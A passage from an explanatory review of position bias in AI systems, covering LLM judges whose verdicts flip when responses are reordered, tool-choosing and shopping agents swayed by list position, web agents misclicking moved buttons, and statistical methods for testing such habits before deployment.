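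In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. The first summary was labeled A in both layouts, so a preference for one letter can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from favoring A to favoring B.

The most obvious difference between the studies is the models. Zarei and colleagues used judges from 2024 and 2025, and models of that age also did badly in the October study. But age is not a reliable guide. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first response was from one half. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was off by 0.083 and the older GPT-4o by 0.045. The best and worst were Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B at 0.192. (They had switched off built-in reasoning, which may have hurt some of the newer models.)

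That measure can also miss a lot of flips. If F is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the first response both times, and S the share in which it picks the second both times, then

share of verdicts for the first response = 0.5 + (F − S)/2

For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, this gives 0.5 + (0.52 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.76, which shows a clear bias. For GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first, 24% of the verdicts flipped, but the flips went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the result is 0.495, close to the unbiased value of 0.5.

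Flip rates also depend on the pairs being compared. The summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other and had the same length, so a judge that had to name a winner often had little basis for choosing. The pairs in the October study came from datasets in which someone had marked one response as better, and the 2026 judges agreed with that label 72% to 80% of the time. Norman and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty. Among 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat responses, and 17% on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which response is correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set.

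However, Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs that flipped were only negligibly more similar than those that didn't. All the pairs were so similar that this comparison was unlikely to show much difference.

Ties don't fully explain why judges' choices change with the order of the answers. When Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "Equal", outright flips became rarer in seven of the eight rows. But many judges now said "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. If those cases count as disagreements, the total rose in six rows. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never said "Equal", yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70%, apparently because the change in the prompt itself shifted its choices. In the October study, requests that ended without a verdict were rare, so ties can't account for its low figures.

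Outright flips fell to between 2% and 10% when the judges could declare a tie and wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on four criteria, such as fluency. But they named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, and in most of the others they said "Equal" both times.

Noise accounts for most of one judge's flips and few of the others'. Zarei and colleagues sent the same prompts again, with the summaries first, and counted changed verdicts. Subtracting these gives a rough equivalent of the October study's excess:

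| Judge | Flipped by the swap | Changed by repetition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 1.6% | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 12.8% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7% | 4.1% | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7% | 14.9% | 9 |

GPT-OSS-120b, at 9, is close to the 2026 judges. It is the only judge of the four that reasoned at some length before answering. Zarei and colleagues told the judges to think step by step but return only the verdict, so a model without hidden reasoning could not work through any steps before answering. In the October study, the language models wrote a short explanation before each verdict. This fits the multiple-choice results, in which extended reasoning nearly removed the gap.

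The two studies are therefore compatible. Newer models, clearer differences between the responses, room to reason and subtracting noise all lower the figure, and the October study had all four. Running the 2026 judges on the matched summaries would show how much each one contributes. Until someone does that, "almost gone" is safe to say only of pairs with a fairly clear winner.

### What a flipped verdict is worth

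Flips matter more when one response is better than the other. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Swapping the order of the responses flipped between 32% and 50% of the verdicts. Repeating 100 of the pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping them changed 19 to 47, so noise does not explain the flips.

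Even when a judge picked the same winner in both orders, it was right only 60% to 69% of the time. When its verdict flipped, the verdict from the first order was right only 47% to 51% of the time. The second range is near 50% partly because a judge that picks a different winner in each order is right in exactly one of them. Its accuracy over both orders therefore has to be 50%, the same as guessing, however good the judge is otherwise.

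Reordering the answer options changed Laya's answers mostly on questions that were hard for it. Khan and Logesh gave it 951 questions, each with the options in several orders, and its answer changed at least once on 25.8% of them. Its average accuracy was 42% on those questions and 79% on the rest. Among the third of questions where it was least confident, its answer changed on 54%, compared with 8% among the third where it was most confident. This suggests that the order often determines the answer when the content doesn't clearly favor one option.

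Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot replace swapping the responses, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent across repeats. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge when shown the same pair again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias.

Shaik and colleagues also found that a judge's internal activations partly predict whether it will flip. They trained a simple classifier on each judge's activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The classifier needs these activations, so it can't be used on a model that is available only through a company's interface.

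### Small, fast decision models

Decision models are a new kind of judge that, like Laya, returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them. A typical one cost 37 times less and answered six times faster than the language models of 2026.

All eight models had a position bias, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. The excess was 8 points for Jev, one of the least biased, and 24 for Tev1, the most biased. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, so they look very dependable if tested only by repetition.

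Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, whose verdicts hardly depended on the order of the answers when it judged as an ordinary language model. Something in the conversion seems to have brought the bias back. The cause could be the extra training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the program reads off the verdict, and the experiment can't separate these.

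Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models on JudgeBench, where judging each pair of responses requires some checking of facts or reasoning. Swapping the responses changed 7.7% to 12.9% of the strongest models' verdicts and 38.6% of those of Kev-4B, a small model. This puts the strongest models in the same range as many ordinary language models.

### Why the order matters to a transformer

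Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens and use a mechanism called attention to let each token draw on information from other tokens. Researchers have proposed three sources of position bias in transformers: causal attention, position encoding and skewed training data.

Attention is causal if a token can draw only on the tokens before it, as in most models that write text. If q is the question and o₁, o₂ and so on are the options, then what the network computes at option k has the form

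hₖ = F(q, o₁, …, oₖ)

The model processes each option with information about only the options before it. Swapping two options changes what it computes for both, so it may change its choice. This doesn't establish which position the model will favor.

There is little evidence that causal attention is the main cause of the bias. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work that found causal attention favors early text, but their own judges favored the second summary when the article came last. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the candidates and Phi-4-mini directed more of its attention to the later ones, yet both mostly chose early ones. The bias can also occur without causal attention. In a test with five types of hardware failure, reordering changed 31.7% of the answers from Laya, whose attention runs in both directions, and 2.4% of those from Gemma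 4 31B, a far larger model that writes text.

Position encoding gives the network information about each token's position. Laya uses a common method called rotary encoding, which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that grows with its position. This makes attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them, so an option next to the question can have a different influence from the same option further away. The preference for the summary next to the article would be consistent with an effect of distance, although Zarei and colleagues didn't test this.

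The best evidence for position encoding comes from an experiment on Laya. Khan and Logesh trained it further on 2,818 questions, using two layouts. The usual layout placed the options one after another. In the new one, every option started at the same position number and no option could attend to another. The flip rate was 7.2% with the usual layout and 0.5% with the new one, and accuracy was almost the same. With twelve identical options, the most favored position got 2.2 times as much probability as the least favored in the usual layout and 1.2 times as much in the new one. Since the new layout changed both the position numbers and the attention between options, the experiment doesn't show which matters more. It also tested only one small model, so the result may not carry over to large models that write text.

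Training data can create the habit if correct answers, or particular options, usually appear in the same position. To test how option order in training affects the habit, Khan and Logesh trained Laya on the same questions with the options either shuffled or in a fixed order. The flip rate fell from 25.8% before this training to 7.2% with shuffling and 11.4% without it, so most of the improvement came from learning the task. The effect of shuffling is less certain, because the results overlapped when they repeated the training with other random seeds. Flip rates ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. The correct answers in their data were spread evenly over the positions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a lopsided answer key.

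The preference for a letter seems to have a different origin from the preference for a place. With twelve identical options, the new layout cut the probability that would have to move between places from 22% to 2%, but the probability that would have to move between letters fell only from 13% to 6%. Position numbers can't explain a preference for one letter over another, so the remaining letter preference probably comes from the model's training text.

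## Language-model agents choosing tools, products and buttons

A language model that answers questions or compares essays produces only text, but one that works as an agent acts on its choices by calling a company's service, buying a product or clicking a button. A preference for options in a particular position in a list can then affect which supplier earns money, what the user pays and whether the job gets done.

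### What the agent sees

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a description of the current situation, the model outputs an action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result.

Some actions call tools, which are outside services such as a weather forecast or an email sender. A directory may hold thousands of tools, so the program first searches it for a few that match the request. The program then puts their names, descriptions and required inputs into the prompt, one tool after another, and the model picks one.

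Other agents use websites. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can see a page either as the code behind it or as a screenshot. A screenshot may show only part of a long page. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents saw a window 1,200 pixels high that moved 600 pixels with each scroll, so they had to scroll to find items lower down. They clicked by giving the coordinates of a point.

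An agent should call the same tool wherever it stands in the list, but its click should follow a button that moves.

### Five tools that do the same job

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real services that do the same job, such as translating text. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five services could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list of services by one place each time so that every service appeared once in every position.

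Their measure of position bias is

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to place i. It gives the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. They calculate a second figure in the same way from the share that went to each service.

A model that always picks the first tool has a position bias of ½(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8. Its preference among services is 0, because each service was first equally often. A model that always picks the same service has a position bias of 0 and a service preference of 0.8. The two scores average 0.4 for both models.

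| Model | Position bias | Preference for particular services | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 | 0.377 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.249 |

All seven models were strongly biased, though newer models have since replaced them. Within a group of services, a model usually strongly preferred one service or one position, but rarely both. This is partly because a model that always picks the same service picks each position equally often. But it also suggests that position matters most when no service stands out.

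Blankenstein and colleagues could only partly explain why a service stands out. The best predictor was how closely its description matched the request, but seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models picked each service.

### A preference that reverses

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) mainly tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. In each trial, the model received one request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool. Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders.

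When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was 72 points higher than the second's in both models, which means a split of about 86% to 14%. The gap changed greatly with the content of the listings. These are the figures for nano:

| The two listings | First place minus second place, in points |
|---|---|
| Identical | +72 |
| Equally suitable, without sales language | +47 |
| One tool doesn't cover the region or language needed | 0 |
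| One tool has too small a numeric limit, and its listing praises it | −71 |

In the last row, nano strongly favored the second position. For mini, the gap was −14 points in that row, compared with +78 when the listings were equally suitable.

In an earlier, exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models chose the first tool at least 80% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 21% of the time. A tester therefore can't assume that a model favors the first tool, or that its preference with one set of listings will hold with another.

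### Harm to suppliers and harm to users

If two tools are identical, an agent that favors the first doesn't harm the user, but it does harm the supplier listed second. That supplier gets about 14% of the calls instead of half, and suppliers often charge per call. If a directory always lists its tools alphabetically, the same supplier is at a disadvantage on every request.

Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that could do the job, and then picked one of those at random. This was meant to counter both the advantage of being listed first and any preference for a particular service, whereas shuffling the list would only spread the advantage of being first among the tools. Over 99% of the tools the model listed were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones, so some suppliers could still lose business unfairly.

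Order harms the user when it leads the agent to pick a tool that can't do the job. When one tool didn't support the required region or language, nano and mini always picked the other, whatever the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less reliable. In one of Wang's exploratory tests, it picked a tool with the wrong coverage, but praise in its listing, 18% of the time. Nano and mini did make mistakes with numeric limits. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time when neither listing contained praise, and 80% of the time when that tool's listing did.

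In the four kinds of task with numeric limits, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the weaker tool's listing contained praise. The 71-point gap between the two orders implies that it did so about 85% of the time when the capable tool was listed second, but only about 14% when it was listed first. The tools and the request were the same in both orders, so whether the user's job got done depended largely on the order of the list.

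Giving the limits as separate fields, without sales language, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% and shrank the gap from −71 to −20 points. So order did the most harm when the listing made it hard to tell which tool was suitable.

Many real choices fall between these cases, because both tools can do the job but one is slower, less reliable or more expensive. An agent that chooses by position may waste the user's time or money while still completing the task.

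### Shopping from a page of eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They gave models a screenshot of the page and asked them to buy a good product for a typical person. They generated 500 random pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every page, they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored".

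The randomization let them separate the effect of position from everything else. They fitted a standard model of choice in which product j gets a score Uⱼ, the sum of separate contributions from its position, price, rating and so on. The probability that the agent buys it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. If the products are identical, only position is left. The estimates then imply these shares, in percent, where an even split would be 12.5:

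| Model | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Bottom 1 | Bottom 2 | Bottom 3 | Bottom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

All three models favored the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left corner, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row made it nearly six times as likely to sell.

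A product's position could also cost the user money. By these estimates, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price by 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 or 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and still sell as often. The larger figures are rough because few of the random price changes in the experiment were that big.

The models still favored certain positions when they got the products as a plain text list instead of screenshots, so misreading screenshots does not fully explain the preferences. With the text list, all else being equal, Claude Sonnet 4 favored the first product over the last by odds of 7.5 to 1, and GPT-4.1 by 2.9 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third position.

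A model's preference can also change from one version to the next. Allouah and colleagues first tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which slightly favored the bottom row. Google then replaced it with the official release, which favored the top row by odds of 1.8 to 1. Several products gained or lost a large share of sales, although nothing in the shop had changed. An operator may not notice such an update. Blankenstein and colleagues got erratic results from DeepSeek because its maker had changed the model between their runs without announcing it.

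### Telling the model to ignore position

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to ignore position. Allouah and colleagues added an instruction not to be influenced by where a product was on the page. In another version, they also said that the user was price sensitive. The table gives the odds of choosing a product in the top row relative to the same product in the bottom row, so 1 means no preference:

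| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Ignore position | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Telling the model to ignore position helped only a little. Adding that the user cared about price helped more, although it gave Gemini a slight preference for the bottom row. This fits the results for tools, where order mattered less when the model had a clear basis for choosing.

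These models date from 2025. Newer ones may follow the instruction better, but the 2026 results for GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that strong preferences for particular positions persisted.

### Are people more biased?

People also favor the top of a list, sometimes more than language models do. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs in an online market. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 13 language models in place of people in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

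In the new version, each simulated listener had an age, a country and favorite kinds of music. It read 48 song titles and picked four whose lyrics it wanted to see. One condition gave no information about other listeners' choices and shuffled the titles each time, so that any preference for a position in the list would show. Most models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, picked almost evenly from the whole list. Only two small models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, preferred early titles, and their preference was modest, much weaker than that of people in the original experiment.

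The comparison is loose because people listened to different songs and decided for themselves how many to try, while the models read lyrics and always picked four. Reading 48 titles is also more work for a person than for a model, which gets the whole list at once.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o chose evenly among the song titles but showed position bias when choosing between two neutral tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the second tool, and GPT-4o always picked the first. The models probably chose evenly among the titles because the titles differed and the simulated listeners had tastes, so the models could base their choices on more than order.

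Yu and colleagues took real pages from shopping, travel and news sites and moved the first item to the middle or the end. Clicks on it fell for nearly every agent and site. UI-TARS 7B, a small open model, clicked the item in 25.6% of runs on average when it came first and 11.1% when it came last. Like a person, an agent that has to scroll can save steps by choosing early, but this can't explain the shopping results, because all eight products fitted in one screenshot.

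Even a weak preference for items at the top of a list can have a growing effect if agents' choices change the order that later agents see. Hashemi and colleagues point out that if the list ranks items by popularity, this preference could keep an early leader in first place. A shop that ranks products by sales could have this problem if many of its customers use the same agent.

### Buttons that move or shrink

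A web agent may also have learned where a button usually is. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 390 steps from recorded tasks on real websites. The model saw one screenshot and one instruction, such as to click the "Submit" button, and succeeded if its click landed inside the right element. The researchers then made three altered versions of each page:

- one showed the page at 70% of its normal size
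- one shuffled the buttons and changed their style
- one shrank the text but kept the layout

They tested three models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from Qwen2.5-VL. Each row below covers 4,680 pairs of runs, one on the original page and one on the altered page:

| Change | Outcome flipped | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 15.5% | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |
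| Shuffled and restyled | 14.9% | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 10.7% | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points |

Shuffling and restyling flipped almost as many outcomes as zooming out did, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy hardly changed. Some flips in each row may be ordinary variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues examined individual failures on the zoomed-out pages and found the model clicking whatever was now where the target would be at normal size. The model had not seen the normal page during that test, so it must have learned roughly where such a button goes from its training data. This failure resembles that of the robot arm that closed its gripper where the bottle used to be.

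It is less clear how much of the loss comes from this habit. Zooming out also makes every target smaller, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Shuffling the buttons, which moves targets without shrinking them, caused little net loss. A better test would move the buttons a long way but keep them the same size.

(The paper's most striking figure, a drop in accuracy of 27 to 56 points, has a different cause. It compares instructions that name the target with instructions such as "click the button above 'Email'", on unaltered pages.)

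### Extra training that made things worse

Training on varied examples, the usual way to remove a habit like this, failed here. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further on altered pages using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. None of their mixtures of altered pages improved average accuracy, and training on about 25,000 examples did more damage than training on 6,500. On zoomed-out pages with instructions that named the target, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% with the larger set.

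Training on 25,000 ordinary examples from other collections also lowered accuracy, so the training method may be the problem, rather than the altered pages. The added weights made up only 0.042% of the model, which may be too few to learn a general rule about pages. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether fuller training on altered pages would work, as varied demonstrations did for robot arms.

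### Newer web agents

Newer and larger models also have trouble with altered screens. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent programs on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without everyday disturbances such as pop-ups, slow loading and confusing labels. One program used Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest used GPT-5.5. A task counted as solved if the agent completed it at least once in three attempts.

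Disturbances reduced the number of solved tasks by 13.8% to 78.6%, depending on the program. These are relative figures, so a program that normally solved half of the tasks would solve between about 11% and 43% of them. The experiment shows that capable models are still fragile on untidy screens. It doesn't measure how much they rely on a button's usual place, because it mixes many kinds of disturbance and most of them don't move anything.

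### Left and right on a web page

Websites in Arabic and Hebrew usually mirror the layout of English ones, with the menu and the start of each line on the right. Comparing an agent's behavior on the English and Arabic versions of a site is therefore close to a reflection test, but the versions also differ in language. The multiple-choice results showed that a model's position bias can differ greatly between languages. A cleaner test would mirror the layout of an English page, keep the words readable and replace "left" with "right" in the instruction.

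*GUI-Perturbed* has no mirrored pages, but one of its results suggests that they would be worth testing. The models found targets more accurately when the instruction described them as to the right of something than when it described them as to the left or above. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data or the order in which the models process parts of an image may be responsible. The targets on the right may also have been easier to find, for example because a search button often stands to the right of its text box. Mirroring the pages would help to separate these explanations. If the models are better at "right" as a direction, they should do better on the targets that mirroring moves to the right. If the targets originally on the right were easier to find, the models should still do better on those same targets after they move to the left.

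## How to test and correct a system before deployment

A tester can look for habits like these before a robot or language-model agent goes into use. The procedure is much the same for reflections and reordered lists, and a fictional example illustrates most of it. A company has trained a small wheeled robot to take parcels along office corridors. The robot steers by camera and follows instructions such as "second door on the right". The company has a simulator and 200 test tasks, and wants to know whether the robot will cope with a building with a different layout.

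### Finding what never varied in training

The first step is to list everything that stayed the same throughout training even though the task didn't require it to. A short program can count much of this, such as how often the target was on each side or how often each position in a list held the correct answer. In the company's data, the delivery door was on the right in every corridor.

Some regularities are combinations of features, so counting each feature separately misses them. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. In its training mazes, the reward was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The agent found the reward about 99% of the time. But it was following the floor, so it did no better than chance when the researchers moved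 the reward independently of the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position, still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

A reflection would have exposed this fault, since it moves the reward to the other arm but leaves the floor as sand. But the failure would have looked like a problem with left and right, and the tester would have had to change the floor separately to find the real cause. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the cause can be much harder than noticing that something is wrong.

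### Changing the layout but not the task

The tester then chooses a transformation that breaks the regularity. For the delivery robot, this is a left-right reflection, which the company can create by rebuilding each corridor in the simulator with the doors, furniture and people on the opposite side. The robot steers as usual, but the instruction has to change to "second door on the left", and the door signs have to stay readable. If the company flipped the camera's pictures instead, it would also have to reverse the steering commands, and the signs would appear backwards.

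Before testing the robot, the company should confirm that the mirrored tasks are as hard as the originals. A route planner that knows the whole map should take the same time to reach the door in both versions. A stricter check is to record a successful run, swap left and right in every steering command, and play the commands back in the mirrored corridor. The robot should trace the mirrored path. If it drifts off, the simulator, the mapping of the commands or the robot's own body isn't symmetric.

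Reference solvers can be inconsistent too, as Stockfish was at low search depths. A tester can drop pairs whose two members the solver scores differently, as Hu and colleagues did. This should be done before the test, because removing "unfair" pairs afterwards can also remove the failures.

A person may have to check whether reordering a list of text changes its meaning. Answers such as "All of the above" and "both A and C" change their meaning when the options move. Order can also carry information, as in search results sorted by relevance.

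### Running matched pairs

Each task now runs twice, once in the original environment and once in the mirrored one. Everything else should match, including the time limit, the model version and the random seed that controls the simulated pedestrians. Alternating original and mirrored runs is safer than finishing one batch first, because an unannounced model update between batches would look like an effect of the mirroring.

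For language models, the prompt's wording also has to stay fixed. Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" option to the prompt changed the winner in 24% of the comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini picked a winner both with and without that option. Repeating the same prompt changed the winner in about 2%.

These are the robot's results:

| | Succeeds when mirrored | Fails when mirrored | Total |
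|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the original | 148 | 24 | 172 |
| Fails in the original | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The success rate fell 8 percentage points, from 86% to 78%. Of the 200 tasks, 24 changed from success to failure and 8 from failure to success, so the outcome changed in 32 tasks, a flip rate of 16%.

Refusals and crashes belong in this table. Suppose that in 30 of the 44 mirrored failures the robot stopped at the start and reported that it couldn't find the door. If the company left those tasks out, the mirrored success rate would be 156 out of 170, or 92%, and the robot would seem to do better in mirrored corridors. Simulator crashes are different because the robot doesn't cause them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews the evidence on programming agents and finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.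 The company can rerun tasks in which the simulator crashed, provided that it uses the same rule for both versions and reports how many there were.

### Could the loss be chance?

McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results of this kind, uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. The 148 tasks that succeeded both times and the 20 that failed both times give no evidence about which version is harder. If reflection made no difference, each of the other 32 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 32 tosses of a coin. With b = 24 and c = 8,

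z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 16 / √32 ≈ 2.8

A fair coin would give a value this far from zero about once in 200 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would lower z to about 2.1, because the comparison would then include all the variation in difficulty between tasks.

The formula is an approximation, and a common correction subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this correction, which gives z ≈ 2.65 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the coin-toss probability exactly when comparing two language models. For the robot, the exact probability is 0.7%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 pairs changed.

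A statistically clear result may not show whether the loss is large enough to matter. The 95% interval for the robot's net loss is 8 ± 5.4 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from 2.6 to 13.4 points. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance that an effect on judges mattered only if the whole interval lay above 5 points. The robot's result is unclear by that standard. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would be 8 ± 2.7 points, which would just meet the standard.

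These calculations assume the tasks are independent. If all 200 came from ten buildings, a single difficult building could account for many of the failures, and the interval should be wider. Mandujano Reyes (2026) gives a method for related questions and for comparing more than two systems in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. A tester who tries many transformations also needs a stricter threshold, since 20 harmless ones would produce about one false alarm at the usual 5% level.

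### Measuring the noise floor

The flip rate of 16% includes changes that would have happened anyway. To find out how many, the company reruns the 200 original tasks. If 20 outcomes change, the noise floor is 10% and the excess is 16 − 10 = 6 percentage points.

Agents can realistically have a noise floor that high. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, two runs of the same agent gave different outcomes on 11.5% of 980 tasks, even with the randomness setting at zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents. Across ten runs of the same 500 tasks, an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended in different solutions. Setting the randomness to zero didn't help,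 partly because of rounding and how servers batch requests.

The robot's excess of 6 points is smaller than its net loss of 8, which looks contradictory. To see why it isn't, take one task that the robot completes with probability p in the original and q in the mirrored version:

- An original and a mirrored run differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- Two original runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

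Subtracting the second from the first gives

excess = (p − q)(2p − 1)

If the robot always completes the original (p = 1), the excess equals the true loss, p − q. But if it completes the original half the time and the mirrored version never, the excess is zero, because half of the pairs differ whether the second run is mirrored or repeats the original. The excess can therefore miss an effect but never overstates one. Lukassen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for judges, where a change caused by chance can undo one caused by the swap.

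The excess also needs testing, since 32 flips isn't far above 20. If reflection had no effect, the mirrored run would be equivalent to another rerun. A program can therefore swap the two labels at random within each task, thousands of times, and count how often an excess of 6 points appears. The result depends on how many tasks changed in both the reruns and the mirrored runs. If none did, z would be 12/√52, or about 1.7, which is weak evidence. If ten did, z would be 12/√32, or about 2.1.

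The best remedy is to run both versions of each task several times. This gives estimates of p and q and shows whether the robot is less predictable in mirrored corridors, which rerunning only the originals can't show.

### When the averages match

Suppose the robot had instead succeeded in 172 mirrored tasks, losing 24 successes and gaining 24. The net loss and z would both be zero, but the outcome would have changed in 48 tasks, or 24%. With a noise floor of 10%, that would be strong evidence that the layout affects what the robot does. For example, the robot might handle left turns badly and right turns well, and the set of corridors might contain equal numbers of each.

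Large changes in task results can cancel out in the average score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and the score changed on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model, while the average hardly moved. In a larger set of tasks that one model ran five times each, it completed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. This inconsistency matters to anyone who relies on a particular task, so a test report should give the net loss, the flip rate and the noise floor together.

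### Choosing the orders of a list

A scene has only one left-right reflection, but five options have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Running all of them would turn 200 tasks into 24,000 runs. The five rotations that Blankenstein and colleagues used for lists of tools are far cheaper:

ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC, EABCD

The five rotations balance the position of each option, but not which option comes just before it. B comes directly after A in four of the five orders, and C never does. If B looks better after A, perhaps because A is an expensive version of the same thing, the rotations can't separate that effect from a real preference for B.

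Ten orders are enough to balance both the places and the neighbors of five options, A to E. The first two orders are ABECD and its reverse, DCEBA. Each gives four more when every letter is repeatedly replaced with the next one (A with B, and so on, with E becoming A). Across the ten orders, every option is in each place twice and directly follows every other option twice.

Random orders are a simpler choice, especially for long lists. Blankenstein and colleagues got very similar results with random orders and with rotations, so which tools were next to each other probably mattered little in their tests. Testing only a list and its reverse is riskier, because the middle option in a list of five stays in the middle.

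### Comparing the repairs

If the test finds a habit, the company can retrain the robot or change how it uses the robot it has.

| Repair | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training | New data and retraining | The new cases are too few or too much like the old ones |
| Symmetry augmentation | Mirrored copies and retraining | Wrongly mirrored actions or words teach the wrong behavior |
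| Built-in symmetry | A new network and retraining | The network can't learn a justified preference, and can stall when both sides are equal |
| Random order or reflection in use | Almost nothing | Each decision is as unreliable as before |
| Fixed order or orientation in use | A sorting rule | The habit remains and always favors the same options |
| Averaging in use | One run of the model per order or reflection | An average of two good movements can be a bad one |

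Of these options, only retraining can teach the robot something new. The company's simulator can already build mirrored corridors with readable signs, so training on a mixture of ordinary and mirrored corridors is probably its best option. The amount needed is hard to predict, as the difference between CoinRun and the grid games showed. Built-in symmetry would remove the need to estimate it, but is a poor fit for a building where robots have to keep right.

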